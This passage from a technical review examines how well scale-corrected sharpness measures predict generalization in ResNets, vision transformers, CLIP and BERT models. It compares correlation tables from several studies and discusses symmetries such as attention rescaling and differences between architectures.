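Overall, the share of agreeing pairs rose from 59% to 82%. Among the single-setting comparisons, only the one for weight decay improved by a large amount. With a box-shaped region instead of the ball, the correlation for weight decay rose even more, from −0.469 to 0.656.

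Weight decay shrinks the filters, which raises uncorrected sharpness, but it also often improves generalization. Uncorrected sharpness therefore tends to rank these networks in the wrong order. In this experiment, weight decay varied by a factor of 10,000, so there were large differences in filter scale to correct for.

The correlations are probably somewhat too high, because Kwon and colleagues chose each measure's radius to maximize its correlation on the same networks. They did this for both measures, though, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two correlations.

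In other early work, Tsuzuku and colleagues reported a high correlation between normalized sharpness and generalization in ResNets on CIFAR-10, and Petzka and colleagues found a high correlation for relative flatness in a small convolutional network. In a 2020 benchmark, Jiang and colleagues also found that some sharpness measures correlated well with generalization on small image datasets. Dziugaite and colleagues objected that averages like those in the benchmark can hide settings in which a measure fails.

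### Vision transformers, CLIP and BERT

Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested adaptive sharpness on much larger models, looking for evidence of either of two hypotheses. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness correlates highly with test error. The weak one is only that the flattest models generalize well, so some sharp models could too.

The first experiments used 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different augmentation, weight decay and dropout. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, so there was plenty of variation to predict. Other experiments used transformers pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet, 72 classifiers based on CLIP, and 50 BERT language models. The BERT models were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and differed only in their random seed.

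The table gives the range of $\tau$ between adaptive sharpness and test error over three radii. Logit normalization removes the effect of the overall size of the class scores.

| Models | Worst case, normalized logits | Worst case, ordinary logits | Average case, normalized logits | Average case, ordinary logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | −0.11 to 0.09 | −0.42 to −0.34 | 0.42 to 0.46 | −0.55 to 0.13 |
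| Pre-trained on larger ImageNet | −0.49 to −0.45 | −0.13 to −0.10 | −0.25 to −0.11 | −0.11 to −0.02 |
| CLIP | −0.08 to 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.20 | −0.21 to −0.03 | 0.06 to 0.19 |
| BERT | −0.09 to 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.04 | −0.37 to 0.01 | −0.34 to 0.04 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that neither hypothesis holds in any of these settings. Average-case sharpness with normalized logits was a partial exception. It had a moderate positive correlation on the models trained on ImageNet, and this correlation hardly depended on the radius. But the correlation was negative in the second and third rows, and zero or negative for BERT. On the same 56 models and at the same radius, switching off logit normalization changed $\tau$ from 0.46 to −0.55. How a measure treats the classifier's confidence can thus matter as much as how it corrects for weight scale.

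In the first group, worst-case sharpness with normalized logits mainly separated models trained with dropout, or a similar method that skips whole layers, from models trained with neither. The two clusters did not differ clearly in test error.

The ordinary BERT test is weak because all 50 models had nearly the same accuracy on it. A second test used sentences designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. Error rates on one part of it ranged from 45% to 95%, which is enough variation to test the measures. The worst-case measures still had correlations with error of only −0.24 to −0.09. One average-case measure reached −0.58, which means sharper models tended to do better.

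### The effect of training settings

The ImageNet results could have arisen because the models were transformers, because the dataset was large, or because training had stopped too far from a minimum, where worst-case sharpness measures slope more than curvature. To test these explanations, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. They varied the learning rate, the strength of sharpness-aware minimization, the data augmentation, and whether they used mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images.

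One study tested 12 definitions of sharpness at four radii each. For the vision transformers, all 48 correlations with test error were negative, from −0.04 to −0.68. For the ResNets, they ranged from −0.53 to 0.30. The correlation for one worst-case adaptive measure rose from −0.36 to 0.26 as its radius grew eightfold, so choosing the radius after seeing the test errors can change the sign of the correlation.

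Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation and mixup settings, adaptive sharpness correlated strongly with test error. The correlation did not hold when Andriushchenko and colleagues combined ResNets with different settings, as in the four-network example. Missing attention symmetries can't explain this, because ResNets have no attention layers.

Correcting sharpness for weight scale didn't make it much better at predicting generalization in these ResNets either. Uncorrected sharpness gave correlations between 0.14 and 0.30, and no adaptive measure exceeded 0.30. This may be because the experiments didn't vary weight decay, whereas most of the improvement that Kwon and colleagues found came from networks that differed in weight decay.

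Higher learning rates gave networks with lower adaptive sharpness, especially among networks with the same augmentation and mixup settings. When a network trains from scratch, a high learning rate often improves generalization, so flatter networks also tend to generalize better. Fine-tuning can reverse this relationship, because a high rate changes the features that CLIP learned from its much larger dataset, and the original features work better on unfamiliar kinds of images. Worst-case adaptive sharpness had a correlation with test error of −0.51 on artistic renditions of the ImageNet categories and −0.58 on deliberately difficult photographs.

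This also makes some early successes less convincing. Batch size, learning rate and, in normalized networks, weight decay all affect how noisy training is. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that experiments that vary them mostly show the same trend several times.

### A model in which the right measure depends on the data

This problem also occurs in their linear model with coefficients $\beta_i=u_iv_i$, so it is not limited to large networks. They trained 200 such models, each with 200 coefficients, on data for which 90% of the true coefficients were zero.

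The average-case adaptive measure that equals the sum of the absolute coefficients correlated with test loss at about 0.8, better than the uncorrected Hessian trace. Worst-case adaptive sharpness could rank the same models in the opposite order. The worst-case measure would suit data that depend about equally on many inputs, but in practice researchers don't know the rule that generated their data.

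### Correcting for the symmetries of attention

Da Silva and colleagues offered a different explanation for the transformer results, which is that elementwise scaling does not remove the matrix symmetry of attention. They therefore repeated some of the tests with geodesic sharpness, using both the invariant and the mixed metric.

| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, invariant metric | Geodesic, mixed metric |
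|---|---|---|---|
| 72 CLIP classifiers | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 50 linear models, $\beta_i=u_iv_i$ | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |

The correlations became stronger in all three settings and with both metrics. For BERT, the share of agreeing pairs rose from 53% to 64% and 69%. With 35 models, the original correlation of 0.06 is indistinguishable from chance, while 0.28 and 0.38 are more than two and three standard deviations from zero, respectively.

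These numbers are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because da Silva and colleagues correlated sharpness with the generalization gap instead of test error. On the same 72 CLIP classifiers, the correlations with test error were between −0.21 and 0.20. The two targets can rank models differently. A model with 20% training error and 25% test error has a smaller gap than one with 5% and 22% (5 points versus 17), but it makes more mistakes on new data. However, Andriushchenko and colleagues report similar trends for both targets, so other choices, such as the radius, may also explain part of the difference.

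It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from removing the symmetry. The CLIP classifiers all started from one set of pre-trained weights, and the BERT models all started from another. If fine-tuning changed the attention matrices only slightly, the models in each group can't have differed much in which of the many equivalent weight settings they used. The new metrics also change which weight changes count as large, and this alone can change the sharpness ranking of models that compute different functions. One could test this by converting every model's weights to a standard equivalent form before measuring ordinary adaptive sharpness. If the correlation with generalization rose as much as it did with geodesic sharpness, removing the symmetry would be the likely cause of the improvement.

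### The change of sign

Flatter models generalized better among the BERT models but worse among the CLIP classifiers. In a pair of BERT models, the flatter one by the mixed metric would have the smaller generalization gap 69% of the time. This would be true for only about 15% of the CLIP pairs.

Da Silva and colleagues call this one of their surprising results and do not claim to explain it. They found that the sign was the same for both metrics within each task but could change between tasks, and they suggest that the data play a role. Until someone can predict the sign, using the measure on a new task requires test results for several models to learn which direction is better. The unknown sign also makes geodesic sharpness risky as a training penalty, since reducing it could make generalization worse.

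A difference between the two sets of models may help explain the sign of the correlation. The CLIP classifiers varied in learning rate, training length, weight decay and augmentation, any of which could affect both sharpness and the generalization gap. The BERT models differed only in their random seed, so training settings could not have produced their correlation. BERT is therefore the cleaner test of whether sharpness itself is informative about the gap, and its correlation was positive but weaker.

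The sign of the correlation can also depend on the type of measure. For linear models on sparse data, Andriushchenko and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.8 with an average-case measure, while da Silva and colleagues found −0.68 with a worst-case one. Sparse solutions look flatter by the average-case measure and sharper by the worst-case one, so a negative correlation can come from the choice of measure rather than from an unusual task where sharper solutions generalize better.

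### Regularized networks that are sharper and better

Mason-Williams and colleagues compared networks trained with and without common methods for improving generalization. For each of ten random seeds, all versions of a network started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order. The table gives averages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A larger value of either measure means a sharper network.

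| Training | Test accuracy | Generalization gap | Relative flatness | Fisher-Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 28.1 | 34.6 | 0.032 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 27.9 | 59.8 | 0.065 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) | 79.4% | 20.6 | 75.1 | 0.107 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 19.8 | 88.8 | 0.127 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 10.4 | 2,903 | 3.94 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 | 4,971 | 5.57 |

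Both measures rank the six averages in exactly the reverse order of the generalization gap ($\tau=-1$). On CIFAR-100, relative flatness gives $\tau=-0.6$ for the corresponding averages. There were exceptions, such as on TinyImageNet, where SAM alone lowered the Fisher-Rao norm and improved test accuracy.

Here too, the pattern depended on how the networks were trained. Flatter networks had smaller generalization gaps among those trained without regularization, but flatness made no clear difference among those trained with augmentation and SAM.

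Much of the increase in both measures may come from less confident predictions. Mason-Williams and colleagues computed relative flatness only for the output layer, and both this measure and the Fisher-Rao norm fall as predictions become very confident. Adding the generalization gap to the test accuracy gives a training accuracy of about 100% for the baseline, 99.0% with augmentation and 97.7% with augmentation and SAM. Augmentation makes the training task harder and leaves the network less certain about the original images, which would raise both measures. Comparing the networks at equal training loss, or normalizing the logits, would show how much of the difference remains.

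Mason-Williams and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the function the network learns. They trained small networks to separate two concentric circles of points. Both measures rose as the gap between the circles shrank, even though every network classified all the training and test points correctly. When they randomized some of the labels instead, both measures rose and test accuracy generally fell. A high value can therefore come from memorized labels or from a correct boundary that has to be precise.

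### Tests from 2026

Relative flatness did better in a more recent test. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derived an exact formula for the last convolutional layer of an image classifier and reported a strong positive correlation with the generalization gap. Their formula applies when the network averages this layer's outputs over the image and uses the averages as class scores. For one image with predicted probabilities $p_j$, the trace of the layer's Hessian is

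$$\|\bar\phi\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j),$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average image patch that enters the layer. This layer acts as an output layer, so its curvature also falls as the classifier becomes more confident. Relative flatness of an output layer thus had a positive correlation with the gap in this study and a negative one across the six training methods, which makes it hard to treat either sign as a general rule.

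Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues tested a wide range of measures on three kinds of convolutional network in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026). Sharpness measures looked promising on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. On blurred, noisy or otherwise altered images, each measure's usefulness depended on the type of alteration and the architecture. Their sharpness group includes measures with and without a correction for weight scale, so its overall result doesn't show much about whether the correction helps. They also warn that choosing the network with the smallest generalization gap can favor one that is less accurate on both training and test images.

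*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) measured sharpness in language models without correcting for weight scale. Across GPT-2 models trained on Wikipedia text using AdamW with different learning rates, batch sizes and weight decays, sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the gap between test and training loss. Weight scale could have produced some of this correlation, because stronger weight decay under AdamW can greatly raise the curvature by shrinking the weights. Repeating the test with a corrected measure would help show whether it did.

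### Which symmetries the tests left uncorrected

A measure called scale-invariant may still change under some symmetries of the tested networks. The table lists the main ones.

| Study | Measure and networks | What can still change the value, or limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | Elementwise adaptive sharpness, WideResNet | Shifts of the output layer |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Elementwise adaptive sharpness, ResNets and transformers | Shifts of the output layer, and the matrix symmetry of attention |
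| Da Silva and colleagues | Geodesic sharpness, transformers | Shifts of the output layer and, with the mixed metric, the scale of the residual stream |
| Mason-Williams and colleagues | Relative flatness of the output layer | Rescaling individual features and compensating in the output weights |
| Mason-Williams and colleagues | Fisher-Rao norm | Normalized filters contribute nothing directly when the network uses batch statistics |

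Mason-Williams and colleagues also used a third measure, the average loss change at a fixed distance from the weights, which has no correction for weight scale.

### Comparing different architectures

Andriushchenko and colleagues compare only models that share a loss surface, meaning the same architecture and training examples. This excludes even networks that differ only in width or depth. The reason is that invariance relates different weight settings of one architecture. No symmetry relates the weights of a narrow network to those of a wide one, so equal values of a measure need not mean the same thing in both.

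A very simple function already shows the problem. Suppose several linear networks all compute $f(x)=x$ exactly, the inputs have mean zero and variance one, and the loss is half the mean squared error. Write $\beta$ for the slope of the function, which is 1 here. The largest eigenvalue of the elementwise-scaled Hessian is then

$$\sum_i\left(\theta_i\,\frac{\partial\beta}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2,$$

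where the sum runs over all the parameters $\theta_i$.

| Network | Largest scaled eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| One weight | 1 |
| Two weights in a chain | 2 |
| Ten weights in a chain | 10 |
| One hidden layer of 100 units that contribute equally | 0.02 |
| One weight, batch normalization and a learned scale | 1 |

In a chain, changing any weight by 1% changes the slope by 1%, so each weight contributes 1 to the total, which grows with depth. In a network with 100 hidden units, each of the 200 weights affects a hundredth of the slope, and the total is $200\times(1/100)^2=0.02$. If all the weights in this wide network have the same size, using one norm per layer instead of elementwise scaling raises the total to 2, so even the effect of width depends on the choice of scaling.

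The network in the last row has as many parameters as the chain of two weights but half the sharpness, because only the learned scale contributes when normalization uses batch statistics. With stored statistics, the first weight also contributes and the sharpness returns to 2. Sharpness can therefore differ between a normalized and an unnormalized network even when both compute the same function and the sharpness measure is invariant within each architecture.

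Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, doesn't solve this problem when a study ranks networks of different architectures together. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that combining architectures can reverse apparent trends. A safer method is to compute $\tau$ within each architecture and compare the results, because multiplying all of one architecture's values by a positive constant leaves its $\tau$ unchanged. Nakai and colleagues similarly average $\tau$ over groups of networks that differ in a single setting. For one of their three architectures, however, those settings include width and depth, so some groups still compare networks with different loss surfaces.
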